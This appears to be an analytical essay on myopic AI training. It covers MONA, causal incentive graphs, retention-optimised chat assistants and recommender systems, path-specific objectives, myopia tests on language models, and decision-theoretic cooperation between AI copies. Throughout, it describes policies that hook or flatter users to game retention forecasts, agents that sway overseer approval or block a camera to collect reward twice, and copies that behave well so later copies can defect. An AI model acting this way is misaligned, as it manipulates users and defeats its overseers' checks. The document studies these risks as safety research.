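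Ordinary training computes only the current round's reward, so the one-round graph describes it. When a company compares finished versions by how well they retain users, the selection is closer to what the two-round graph describes. The analyst also has to decide whether the decision node stands for one reply or a whole policy. One reply to one student barely changes a predictor that developers refit on millions of conversations, but the choice of a whole policy can change it a lot.

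### The theorem behind MONA

MONA, which trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, has a similar graph to the reply-scored set-up. Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion to prove that MONA removes the incentive to prepare later reward hacks. Their Theorem 3.1 covers an agent choosing an action aᵢ in an episode of T steps, where sᵢ is the state that the action leads to. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every state from sᵢ to s_T and every reward from rᵢ to r_T. A MONA agent has one only on sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval for that step.

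The proof traces the arrows. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each later reward rⱼ is a utility node, because the agent maximises the sum. The path

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

runs from the action to that reward, and every node on it satisfies the criterion. In the MONA graph, the action still affects all the later states. But the later rewards don't count when training evaluates aᵢ, so they are no longer utility nodes, and no utility node lies beyond them. The only paths left are aᵢ → sᵢ → instantaneous reward and aᵢ → sᵢ → approval.

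The theorem's claim that MONA removes these incentives holds for any numerical relationships between the variables in the graph, because the criterion rules out an incentive wherever there is no path. But a path only shows that the graph permits an incentive, so the proof doesn't fully support the claim that ordinary agents do have them.

The result also depends on what the approval node takes as input. If the overseer waits to see the next state before approving, the graph gains an arrow from sᵢ₊₁ to the approval, and the path aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → approval makes possible what the theorem ruled out. The early-signs set-up has this arrow. In the reply-scored set-up, the predictor takes the reply itself as input, so no state of the student comes between the action and the reward.

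Farquhar and colleagues point out that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The reply-scored policy has an equivalent incentive to find replies that f overrates, such as Flattering.

### Predicted clicks in place of real ones

The reply-scored set-up resembles a remedy that Everitt and colleagues proposed for recommender systems. In their example, an algorithm picks posts to show a user and its designers want clicks. The designers don't want it to show polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict. The graph of the ordinary system contains the path

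posts shown → user's changed opinions → clicks (the reward)

so the algorithm can have an incentive to change opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for instance, that emotional users may be easier to predict, so that the algorithm gains by stirring them up.

Their remedy is to train a separate model of the user's original preferences and reward the algorithm for the clicks that this model predicts. The posts still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The algorithm still picks posts that the user wants, because they raise predicted clicks. Farquhar and colleagues describe the example as a special case of MONA in which approval is the whole reward.

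Armstrong and Gorman (2021) criticised this remedy in *Counterfactual control incentives*, but a commenter under their post worked out a case where it helps. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves as soon as a suggestion doesn't appeal. The user clicks any cat post with probability 0.5 and the first panda post with probability 0.4. Clicking the first panda post makes the user so fond of pandas that they click every later one.

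Five cat posts bring 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts bring 0.4 × 5 = 2, so an algorithm rewarded for real clicks shows pandas. An algorithm rewarded for the clicks of the original user, whose interest in pandas stays at 0.4, has an expected reward of only 0.66 clicks from five panda posts, so it shows cats. The commenter called this "a type of myopia" because the algorithm does too little to change the user's mind.

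### When the forecast already contains the influence

Everitt and colleagues write that the remedy requires a model that predicts whether the original user would click, without "baking in" the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. A retention predictor does not meet this condition, and a model that learns from ordinary logs can easily violate it.

Suppose the logs record 100 users to whom an older system offered the five panda posts. Sixty leave at the first post, and the other forty click all five. The logs therefore contain 260 offers of a panda post and 200 clicks, a rate of 77%. Similar logs for cat posts give 50%. A model that learns one click rate for each topic predicts more clicks for pandas, so an algorithm that maximises the model's predictions shows panda posts. The graph of this system is the same as before, with no path from the user's changed opinions to the reward.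 But the algorithm steers users towards pandas just as it would if it were rewarded for real clicks.

Carey and colleagues suggested meeting the condition either by using a model that assumes posts don't affect one another or by collecting data from users who are each shown only one post. The 77% model makes that assumption, so the first method fails on these logs. The second method works here, because the first offers alone give the correct figure of 40%. The commenter thought the second method would leave a real recommender with too little data to work well.

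Neither remedy helps with retention. A click on a post can reflect what the user wanted before seeing it, but whether a student comes back in 30 days depends on what happens to the student after the reply. An accurate forecast for the Hook answer has to include the effect of leaving half the comments until tomorrow, because that is why students come back. In the old conversations, the reply affected the student's curiosity, which then affected whether the student returned. Because f was fitted to those conversations, it predicts the return visit directly from the reply, with the effect of curiosity included.

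The criterion correctly implies that the reply-scored policy gains nothing if this particular student becomes curious. But the policy still chooses Hook, and most students still come back because of it. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy may affect a variable in a particular way even when no instrumental control incentive exists, because the definition ignores side effects. When Armstrong and Gorman pressed the point, one of the paper's authors agreed that the lack of a control incentive doesn't make a variable safe from the agent's influence.

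There is evidence that models fitted to logs learn how recommendations influence users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to predict users' next choices from their past choices and the items shown to them, without giving it the users' preferences or the rules by which those preferences changed. In simulation, the model forecast how preferences would change under a new recommender almost as well as a method given the true rules.

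They also compared a recommender trained with reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement with a myopic one. Both pushed simulated preferences towards a single point, though the myopic one did so less. On a measure that penalises departures from how preferences would otherwise have changed, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than a policy trained to avoid such departures. Myopia therefore reduced the shift in this simulation but did not come close to removing it. The measure treats preferences under a random recommender as the natural ones, which is debatable.

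Removing the path still has an advantage beyond protecting the reward from tampering. Suppose the assistant tries a new tactic, such as warning students that their saved essays will disappear unless they return. If nothing similar appears in the old conversations, f has no data to support a high forecast, so training on its scores wouldn't particularly reinforce the warning. A policy trained on real outcomes would learn to repeat the warning once frightened students came back. The reply-scored policy therefore mostly learns the kinds of influence that earlier assistants already had, along with f's errors. In the refit set-up, this limit lasts only until a new tactic reaches enough students to affect the next predictor.

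### Taking out the part that runs through the student

If the forecast combines good service with influence, developers could try to separate the two. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes doing this by dividing the state of the world into an ordinary part and a delicate part, Z. State is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. One example is a person's political beliefs. Nobody wants to specify which beliefs a recommender should produce, so the method aims to leave the system with no incentive to produce any.

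Their path-specific objective scores an action a by the reward it would earn if the delicate state followed the course it would have taken after a default action ā:

score of a = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

The agent gets credit for all of an action's effects except those that come from changing Z. An agent trained on this objective provably has no instrumental control incentive on Z, because the objective cuts every path from the action to Z.

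In one illustration of path-specific objectives, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long one, because its score is calculated as if the person stays put. If that agent has a 10% chance of acting at random and happens to push the person, it then takes the short path, since the person is already in the river. It responds to the person's position without using the person as a means to its goal.

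In the essay example, let Z be the student's expectation about tomorrow and let Plain be the default action. Suppose that giving half a set of comments to a student who expects nothing more tomorrow has a forecast of 0.55 (an invented figure). Hook's advantage over Plain, 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, then combines a loss of 0.05 from the missing comments with a gain of 0.17 from the changed expectation. The path-specific objective leaves out that gain, so Hook scores 0.55, below Plain. But Flattering still has a forecast of 0.66, because the error in that forecast doesn't depend on the student's expectations. The policy would therefore switch from hooking students to flattering them.

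Developers can set the default by simulating what Z would do under a policy they trust, assuming a rule for how Z changes by itself, or holding Z at its present value. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt interpret Everitt's predicted-clicks remedy as holding Z at its present value, because a frozen model of the user's preferences keeps those preferences fixed. In the reply-scored set-up, developers freeze the predictor's parameters, but its forecasts still describe students whom the replies have changed.

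The early-signs set-up is harder to repair. The reply affects g only through the student's week, so if developers held the whole week at what it would have been after Plain, every answer would get 0.60 and the policy would have nothing to learn. Developers would have to separate visits students make because the assistant is useful from visits they make because they promised. Nobody can observe a student who receives the Hook answer but has the expectations Plain would have created, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that experiments cannot identify most effects of this kind over several steps. Those effects can be computed only in simulations or under extra assumptions.

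They tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating users' interests as delicate and users' loyalty as ordinary. Population-based training ranked the systems by scores that assumed the interests had followed their default course. With each of the three defaults, users' interests drifted less than without the method, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. The interests still drifted, as they did even when a policy recommended articles at random, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see.

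Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They say researchers can show by example that a state is unstable but will struggle to prove that one is stable. Choosing which state to treat as delicate is also a moral decision. They did not treat loyalty as delicate because they assumed a site may earn it by giving good service. An assistant trained to keep users active for 30 days is trained on loyalty itself, so the same choice would leave its main incentive in place.

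Armstrong and Gorman's objection applies here too. They describe a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries a flashy, expensive sword. The player loses, blames the sword and buys one, although a cheaper sword is just as good. The designers could block the effect of the player's opinion of the swords by scoring the matching algorithm as though that opinion had not changed. But the match also teaches the player about the game, and that knowledge still affects the score. Armstrong argued that when a blocked variable is correlated with one that still counts, the algorithm can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the blocked one. A commenter suggested blocking the correlated variables as well, but added that this would eventually leave the algorithm unable to increase purchases, so it might as well choose opponents at random.

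### What the graph leaves open

The path criterion doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows why. It studies when an agent intends an outcome, and its graphical test for intention uses the same kind of path. It proves that for any graph with the right path, one can choose functions that make the agent's utility depend entirely on the outcome. This shows only that such functions exist, so the effect could be too small to matter in a real system with the same graph.

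*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes this kind of analysis as conditional on the graph it starts from, so the graph also has to be correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers have an advantage in drawing it, because many of the arrows follow from how they designed the system. Developers can rule out an incentive on the student's later state by checking every route through which that state could affect the reward, without a theory of how students behave. But such a route can lie outside the reward function. If the developers delete conversations from the training data when the student later complained, the student's later state determines whether a reply counts in training, and the policy can gain from replies that discourage complaints.

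Finally, the criterion describes optimal policies, and a trained network may not be optimal. It can ignore an incentive that it has, or act as if it had one that the criterion rules out. Some of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents learned to cooperate with their future selves, although with a discount rate of zero the next round's reward is not a utility node. Farquhar and colleagues add that if developers give a model a character of its own, the model may pursue long reward hacks that its training never encouraged.

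A policy's good behaviour is weak evidence that the graph explains that behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated a MONA experiment in which an agent on a small grid can block a camera to collect its reward twice, but used a learned model as the overseer. The agent never blocked the camera. The paper warns that the overseer may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. The agent was also trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original.

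A more direct test changes only whether an action is useful. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) does this with language-model agents, comparing tasks where a permitted shortcut is useful to tasks where it is permitted but doesn't help. Developers could test the early-signs policy with pairs of matching conversations. In one, the student could keep a promise to visit every day. In the other, the student mentions that their access to the assistant ends tonight. If the policy asks for the promise equally often in both, it has probably learned a habit of asking and is not responding to what the promise would achieve.

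## Does the trained policy have to think ahead?

The same training could produce a policy that asks for daily promises out of habit, or one that predicts a promise's long-term effects. Only the first has myopic cognition, meaning that it chooses replies without considering their long-term consequences.

### What a high score requires

Ngo argued in his 2020 critique that myopic training gives little reason to expect myopic cognition. In his view, an ordinary learner benefits from planning how to reach states with high reward, and a one-step learner rewarded for the long-run value of each action benefits from the same planning, because it helps the learner find the action with the highest value. The equivalence theorem in the MONA paper shows that both learners should act alike. Shah also doubted that such training would give a generally intelligent system myopic cognition. Hubinger thought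 that, conversely, non-myopic training could produce a myopic agent.

A policy in the reply-scored set-up could choose the Hook answer by predicting that a student with half a set of comments will be curious about the rest, and estimating from that how likely the student is to be active on day 30. If the predictor is accurate across many kinds of conversation, a policy that can do this will score well in all of them.

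But the policy can also reach Hook without predicting anything. The small policy used earlier to illustrate the gradient consists of four adjustable scores, one for each answer. It has no information about students, yet training still brings it to Hook. A language model has to handle far more varied conversations, but it too could learn that replies which postpone something tend to score well. A commenter on Ngo's critique distinguished between whether the best possible policy for a training signal would pursue some strategy and whether a particular training process is likely to produce a policy that does. Ngo's argument mostly addresses the first question.

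His argument also assumes that the reward is a good estimate of long-term value. Where the predictor is wrong, foresight about students can lower the policy's score. Suppose a filter blocks the Hook answer. A policy that predicted students accurately would rate Plain and Flattering equally, since both keep 60% of students. If it picked between them at random, its average score would be 0.63. A policy that had learned which answers the predictor scores higher would always pick Flattering and get 0.66. Training therefore favours knowledge of the predictor over knowledge of students wherever the predictor is wrong about them.

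Developers could look for foresight by changing the predictor's horizon. Suppose the assistant has learned to offer a second review of the essay in three weeks, which raises the 30-day forecast. The developers tell it, without training it further, that a new predictor will forecast activity after two days. A policy that offers the review to raise its score should stop, because a review in three weeks won't bring students back within two days. A policy that has only learned that such offers score well will keep making them until training on the new forecasts discourages them. A policy that plans ahead to keep students for reasons other than its score would also continue, so stopping is the more informative result.

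Another test is to look for replies unlike any that training rewarded. If the assistant begins arranging for students to swap essays the next day, for example, a learned preference for certain phrases does not explain it well. The evidence is still imperfect, because a language model has read about many ways to bring people back and may be reusing one without thinking ahead.

Whether the policy has to think ahead affects which goals it is likely to end up with. Carlsmith expects goals that extend beyond the episode to become more likely when developers train for long-term ends, and he counts "short episodes aimed at inducing long-term optimization" as this kind of training. The reply-scored set-up fits that description.

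### Goals that stop at the output

Commenting on Demski's attempt to define myopia, Hubinger wanted a stricter standard than giving later rewards no weight. He wanted an agent whose goal is a function of its output alone and which disregards the output's effects. He thought an agent with a goal about the state of the world could too easily become a long-term planner, and one with a goal about its own experience might gather resources to simulate itself having that experience.

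Demski pointed out a loophole in Hubinger's requirement. A goal about the world can be turned into a goal about outputs by assigning each output its expected value under the original goal. Hubinger agreed and refined the requirement to a function of the output "that doesn't go through the consequences of said output".

A retention predictor performs the conversion that worried Demski. It turns a goal about the world, that the student be active on day 30, into a score f(x, a) for a reply. f takes only text as input, but it gives Hook 0.72 only because of what students did after similar replies. On the natural reading, then, it does not meet the refined demand, though a reward for keeping comments under 200 words would.

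Hubinger's preferred example was a model rewarded for matching what a trusted overseer would have written. The overseer may think hard about the long-term effects of its own answer, but nobody assesses the effects of the model's answer. Demski replied that if this counts as myopic, then so does copying a far-sighted learner one step at a time, which trains the same behaviour as far-sighted learning. Hubinger agreed that the training would be the same but maintained that the resulting models could differ internally. A model that imitates the far-sighted learner will copy its quirks, while a model that pursues the reward directly will not.

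The predictor's bias toward flattery is a quirk of this sort. If the assistant reliably gives Flattering when Hook is unavailable, that suggests it is aiming at the score rather than at keeping students. Most conversations would not reveal the difference, since the two aims lead to the same reply wherever the forecast is accurate. Another commenter asked Hubinger what in the training would select a model that tries to match the overseer over one that adopts the overseer's goal. Training on forecasts raises the same problem.

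### Three ways a language model can be short-sighted

The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three properties that are often all called "myopia". A model is cognitively myopic if it does not think about the future. It is value-myopic if it places no value on future rewards or, for a model that predicts text, if it values only the accuracy of its next prediction. It is consequence-blind if its choice of actions does not depend on their future effects.

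The post applies these to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Pretraining does not produce cognitive myopia, because thinking ahead improves immediate predictions. To predict the next move in a chess game, it helps to work out how the opponent will respond. Pretraining does not produce value myopia either. In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, the computation for each token can use results computed for earlier tokens, so the gradient also adjusts the earlier computation to improve later predictions. After reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model starts to retrieve facts that may help with later words, such as the tower's location, even though the next word is almost certainly "is".

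Pretraining is consequence-blind, however, because people wrote the text before the model predicted it. In one commenter's example, a model predicts two numbers in turn, and the second is always 0 when the first is 0 and hard to guess otherwise. If predicting 0 made the first number 0, the model could make the second easier to guess. But training supplies the true first number whatever the model predicted, so the model gains nothing by predicting 0 more often.

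Experiments on small models suggest that language models prepare for later tokens, but only modestly. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compares ordinary transformers with versions trained so that each computation serves only its own token, and calls the difference in performance the myopia gap. The gap was small for models the size of GPT-2 and grew with scale. Informal experiments described in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* had similar results. The experimenters trained four models of each kind, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and found almost no gap at the smallest size and a growing gap in larger models. They published no figures and asked readers not to treat this as strong evidence.

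How far a model looks ahead also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's computation before it produces a token contains about the tokens that follow. On text generated from a formal grammar, the information was mainly about the next few tokens. On a long path-finding task, it covered tokens much further ahead, even in models trained only to predict the next token. This fits Ngo's argument, since the models looked ahead when doing so improved their immediate score.

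These results concern tokens within one stretch of text. The report *Scheming AIs* (2023), also by Carlsmith, warns that anyone who treats a single token as an episode will wrongly conclude that training never pushes a language model to think beyond that token. The warning applies within each of the chat assistant's replies, because all the tokens in a reply share one score. Between replies, the reply-scored set-up is value-myopic because later forecasts do not count. It remains open whether the policy is cognitively myopic, for the reasons Ngo gave.

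Training is consequence-blind if the policy's own actions don't influence the data that train it. Reply-scored training meets this condition, but the early-signs and summed set-ups don't, because what a student does after a reply can change the reply's score. Refitting makes the training data depend on the policy's actions from the second round on, much as pretraining stops being consequence-blind when a model learns from text that language models wrote.

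The post acknowledges that consequence-blindness does not limit how a model can behave. A consequence-blind model that predicts what a power-seeking person would do will predict power-seeking actions. Similarly, the reply-scored policy chooses Hook because hooks worked on earlier students.

### What a one-step agent need not know

Part of the question about foresight has a mathematical answer. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent that can achieve many goals must have learned how its environment works. Their goals can be sequences of sub-goals, and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in it. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

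Let P be the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. If n is greater than 1, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can compute an estimate P̂ of that probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a 50% chance and an agent with no failures (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and at most 0.05 at depth 201.

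The method gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways, by making an action succeed at most k times in n tries or by making it succeed more than k times. Each way requires a different first move, so the agent's first move shows which one its policy treats as more likely to work. The experimenter raises k until the agent's choice switches. If the action's true probability of success is 0.7 and there are ten tries, a perfect agent switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65.

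The second theorem concerns myopic agents, which Richens and colleagues define as agents that are optimal at every goal of reaching one of some chosen states on the next step. They prove that nobody can derive any bound on P from such an agent's policy, and conclude that myopic agents don't need a world model. The policy amounts to a list of which action gives the best chance of reaching each target. If all actions have identical effects, every possible list is correct whatever the probabilities, so you can't tell from the list whether an event has a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. Where actions do differ, the list still contains comparisons, such as that Hook is at least as likely as Plain to bring a student back tomorrow.

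This second theorem does not apply to every policy trained with γ = 0, because "myopic" here describes the goals an agent can achieve. The environments in the proof have no rewards or discount rate. Being active in 30 days is not a goal that a student reaches on the next step, so the theorem does not cover a policy trained to maximise that forecast.

The first theorem holds however the agent learned, so it could apply even to a policy with one-step training. Suppose developers had accurate forecasts of the best achievable success for a wide range of multi-step goals, and trained one policy to maximise whichever forecast matched its instructions. By the equivalence theorem, the policy would achieve those goals as well as a planner would. Its behaviour would then have to encode a world model, even though it was trained with γ = 0.

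Neither theorem covers a policy trained only on 30-day retention. The proof of the first requires an agent that handles a whole set of goals, and this policy has only one. The second doesn't apply because that goal extends too far into the future. A policy that always answers Hook is optimal in any world where Hook retains the most students, whether it retains 70% or 7%. So the theorems don't establish that the retention policy must know how students behave, or that it can do without such knowledge if it has to serve varied students.

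Richens and colleagues also caution that their first theorem shows only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Their experiments support the extraction method more than the claim that agents develop such models unprompted, because they built the agents with explicit world models. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method's average error at depth 50 fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training data grew from 500 steps to 10,000. The original proof also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state, but a chat assistant cannot observe a student's intentions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

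### Testing language models for myopia

In 2022, Evan R. Murphy and a co-author ran what they believed was the first public experiment on myopia in a machine-learning model. They asked language models to choose at random between two answers labelled A and B, one toxic and the other a friendly greeting. The labels are neutral, so a model that considers only the next token seems to have no reason to prefer either, but a model that expects to have to write out the toxic answer might avoid its label.

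The experimenters used 1,088 prompts of this kind and 1,122 control prompts in which both answers were toxic or both were friendly. They ran the prompts on four sizes of GPT-3 and on InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of the same models, and compared the probabilities of the two labels. The original models showed almost no preference. Three of the four fine-tuned models clearly preferred the friendly answer, and they showed almost no preference on the control prompts. The evidence is weaker than the number of prompts suggests, because the experimenters made them all by combining about 32 pairs of answers with about 25 templates.

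The experimenters first interpreted the result as a sign of non-myopia but later withdrew this interpretation. A model could associate the label A with the toxic words next to it in the prompt, and avoid the label without anticipating anything. They also learned that OpenAI had fine-tuned most of these models on human-written examples and highly rated samples, without reinforcement learning.

The experimenters planned a follow-up with two kinds of prompt, one that the model could answer with just a label and one that required it to repeat the whole answer. They would count it as non-myopia if the model avoided the toxic option more strongly when it had to repeat it. A commenter doubted that even this test would work. Given an instruction that the assistant never says anything offensive, a model doing ordinary next-token prediction will avoid the toxic label. Developers could train a second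 model to behave the same way without the instruction, and could get the same behaviour from a third by rewarding whole conversations. The commenter thought that either all three models should count as myopic or none should. One of the experimenters replied that training on whole completions makes non-myopic cognition the likelier explanation, but agreed that inspecting a model's internal workings would be a better test if the tools existed.

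The commenter's objection seems right about behaviour, because a model can choose the same label by habit or by forecasting. The experiment also measured foresight over only a few words, so even a clear positive result would not have shown that a model considers what a user will do next month.

The self-play prisoner's dilemma from Krueger and colleagues comes closer to the longer horizon, since cooperating lowers the agent's reward now and raises it in the next round. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a 2023 post by one of the same researchers, proposes running the game on language models but reports no results. Experimenters could explain the model's goal in a prompt, but the outcome might depend on the wording. They could instead fine-tune the model on the game with γ = 0. The post treats cooperation after this fine-tuning as fairly strong evidence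 that the system is malign, and recommends extreme caution with such a system.

That conclusion seems too strong, because simple Q-learning agents sometimes learned to cooperate through averaging alone. A language model may also cooperate by imitating the many accounts of people cooperating in its training data. The post itself raises this problem and notes that the training data probably includes the original paper. A commenter suggested making the test very different from familiar text, perhaps by using an invented language.

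Newer experiments on the ordinary prisoner's dilemma do not show whether a model trained to ignore later rounds would give up immediate reward to do better in them. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies. The models performed about as well as the best of these strategies and detected within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. But opponents who retaliate punish defection within the same game, so cooperation there shows skill at a game whose later rounds count.

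Questionnaires are easier to run but harder to interpret. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) still uses a multiple-choice test from 2022 called Myopic Reward. Each question offers a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, and choosing the smaller reward counts as myopic. The test measures the preferences a model expresses, and models can copy these from people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange about choosing between 20 cents in four weeks and an immediate sum that falls from 20 cents to 13. Asked how it knew its answer, the model attributed it to "a model of common human decision-making". A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, but imitation is a plausible explanation of such answers.

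*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) tests actions instead of stated preferences. Sixteen models each ran six simulated businesses for a quarter under three conditions: a normal quarter, one in which poor service loses customers later, and one with a supply shock. Each model ran every combination three times, for a total of 864 runs, 859 of them with valid scores. In 136 cases from nine of the models, the paper also compares the demand forecasts in a model's notes with the stock it then ordered. This can distinguish a model that fails to foresee a shortage from one that foresees it and does nothing.

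The matched normal quarters are the most useful part of the design. The analysis tracks how much protection against shortages each model buys for its customers from day 14 to day 88, and compares the increase in quarters when customers are lost with the increase in normal quarters. Without the normal quarters, a model that always buys more protection as time passes would seem to have learned from losing customers. Developers could run the same comparison on a policy before and after one-step training on forecasts to test whether that training teaches foresight.

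## What does a myopic decision theory say?

What a policy does depends on its beliefs, its goals, and its decision theory, which is a rule for getting from beliefs and goals to a choice. Two policies with different decision theories could have the same beliefs about how students behave, and both could care only about the forecast for the current reply, yet one would give the Hook answer and the other the Streak answer.

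### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers usually explain the difference with Newcomb's problem. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take both or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor who is right 90% of the time guessed what the person would do. If the predictor expected the person to take only the opaque box, the predictor put $1 million in it, and otherwise left it empty.

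An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what its choice would cause. When it chooses, the million is already either in the opaque box or not, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case, so the agent takes both. Formally, it picks the action a with the highest E[R | do(a)], where R is the reward and do(a) means that an outside intervention sets the action to a, regardless of what would normally have led the agent to choose it. This intervention doesn't change the predictor's earlier guess.

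An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also treats its choice as evidence about things it cannot affect. It picks the action with the highest E[R | a], the average reward given that it chooses a. If it takes only the opaque box, the predictor probably expected that, so this choice is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

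The two theories agree about most everyday choices. They can disagree when something is correlated with the agent's choice but not caused by it, such as the predictor's guess or the choice of an identical copy. Software is commonly copied, and the same chat policy answers every student in every session.

### An agent that doesn't know which session it is in

Suppose an agent values only the forecast for its current reply. A student has two sessions with it, a week apart, and as before, the forecast in the second session depends only on the answer in the first. The agent can't tell which session it is in, thinks each equally likely, and knows that the same policy answers in both.

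An evidential agent reasons that if it gives the Streak answer now, it also gives it in the other session. Its forecast is then 0.58 if this is the first session and 0.95 if this is the second.

| Answer | Forecast if this is the first session | Forecast if this is the second, after the same answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Hook | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
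| Streak | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.765 |

It therefore picks Streak. The averages are half the totals in the summed set-up, so an agent that cares about one forecast makes the same choice as one that adds up both. Streak has the higher average whenever the agent thinks there is more than about a 38% chance that it is in the second session.

A causal agent with the same goal and uncertainty picks Hook. If this is the second session, last week's answer has already fixed the forecast at some value c, which the agent can't change now. Hook is then worth 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5c and Streak is worth 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5c, so Hook wins by 0.07 whatever c is.

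The disagreement depends on the agent not knowing which session it is in. An evidential agent that knows it is in the first session gets 0.72 from Hook and 0.58 from Streak, so it picks Hook. A chat assistant can often tell whether a student is returning, because the conversation it reads includes the record of earlier sessions. It might not be able to tell if it had no memory of those sessions while the predictor read the account's full history. Developers could prevent that by giving the policy everything the predictor reads.

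Uncertainty of this kind can also change a causal agent's choice, as in a variant of the button game from *Open Problems with Myopia*. Pressing still gives a reward of 1, but it now also reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent past step 1,000 would therefore cause its own loss by pressing. If the agent assigns probability q to being past step 1,000, the expected value of pressing is 1 − 10q, so a causal agent, too, refrains when q exceeds 10%.

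The post's other example is a prisoner's dilemma between two myopic players, Alice and Bob. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Defecting is never worse than cooperating, so both defect. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, so that Alice gets the reward for what Bob did and Bob gets the reward for what Alice did. If only one defects, each player now expects (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Cooperating therefore gives an expected reward of 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator, and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector, so both players cooperate out of self-interest.

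Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from a similar thought about Newcomb's problem. The predictor might make its guess by simulating the person, so the person deciding might be the simulation. Taking one box inside the simulation causes the predictor to fill the real box. If p is the probability of being the simulation, taking one box is worth more to a causal agent when p × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − p) × $1,000, which happens when p is above about 0.1%. But this argument only works if the simulated agent cares about the money its real counterpart receives. An agent that values only its own present reward has no reason to care, so a strictly myopic policy should be less open to the argument than an ordinary one.

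### Trade between copies

In the original button game, pressing gives the agent 1 and takes 10 from the next agent. Xu and Hubinger imagine the agent at step T offering its predecessor a deal, in which it refrains from pressing if and only if the predecessor refrained. Each agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 if everyone presses and 0 if everyone refrains. A fully myopic agent would accept the deal, because it benefits in the present step.

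The agents don't have to communicate. If they reason alike and know it, each can conclude that its predecessor probably made the same choice it is about to make. Philosophers call this superrationality. The first agent in the chain loses by refraining, since it has no predecessor whose restraint could benefit it. But *Non-myopia stories* points out that it might refrain anyway if it thinks earlier versions might have existed.

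This undermines the safety case for myopia, which is that a system giving no weight to later rewards would never behave well now in order to defect later. Copies that cooperate across time could behave well now so that later copies can defect, even if none of them gives any weight to later rewards.

As a remedy, Xu and Hubinger suggest an agent with a "dumb decision theory". It would always defect against copies of itself, cheat on deals like the one above, and never doubt which step it is in. It would also refuse to give anything up to benefit earlier versions of itself, and never change itself into another kind of agent. A causal agent meets most of these conditions but fails the last, since it can often do better by changing itself into an agent that cooperates. One commenter doubted that developers could shape an AI's beliefs about its own situation precisely enough, and thought building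 such an agent would be about as hard as aligning one.

### When training removes the cooperation

Training on one-step rewards should discourage this kind of cooperation, because cooperating lowers the reward in the step where it happens. Suppose the policy starts by giving each answer a quarter of the time. In the first session, the update makes Hook more likely and Streak less likely, as in the reply-scored set-up. Forecasts in the second session vary from 0.60 to 0.95, but they depend on an answer from a week earlier, so on average they don't favour any second-session answer. If evidential reasoning led the policy to Streak, training would weaken that reasoning as well as making Streak less likely.

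A commenter under *Open Problems with Myopia* makes this argument for policy-gradient training in general, provided that training includes situations similar enough to the ones that matter. The argument fails in several cases.

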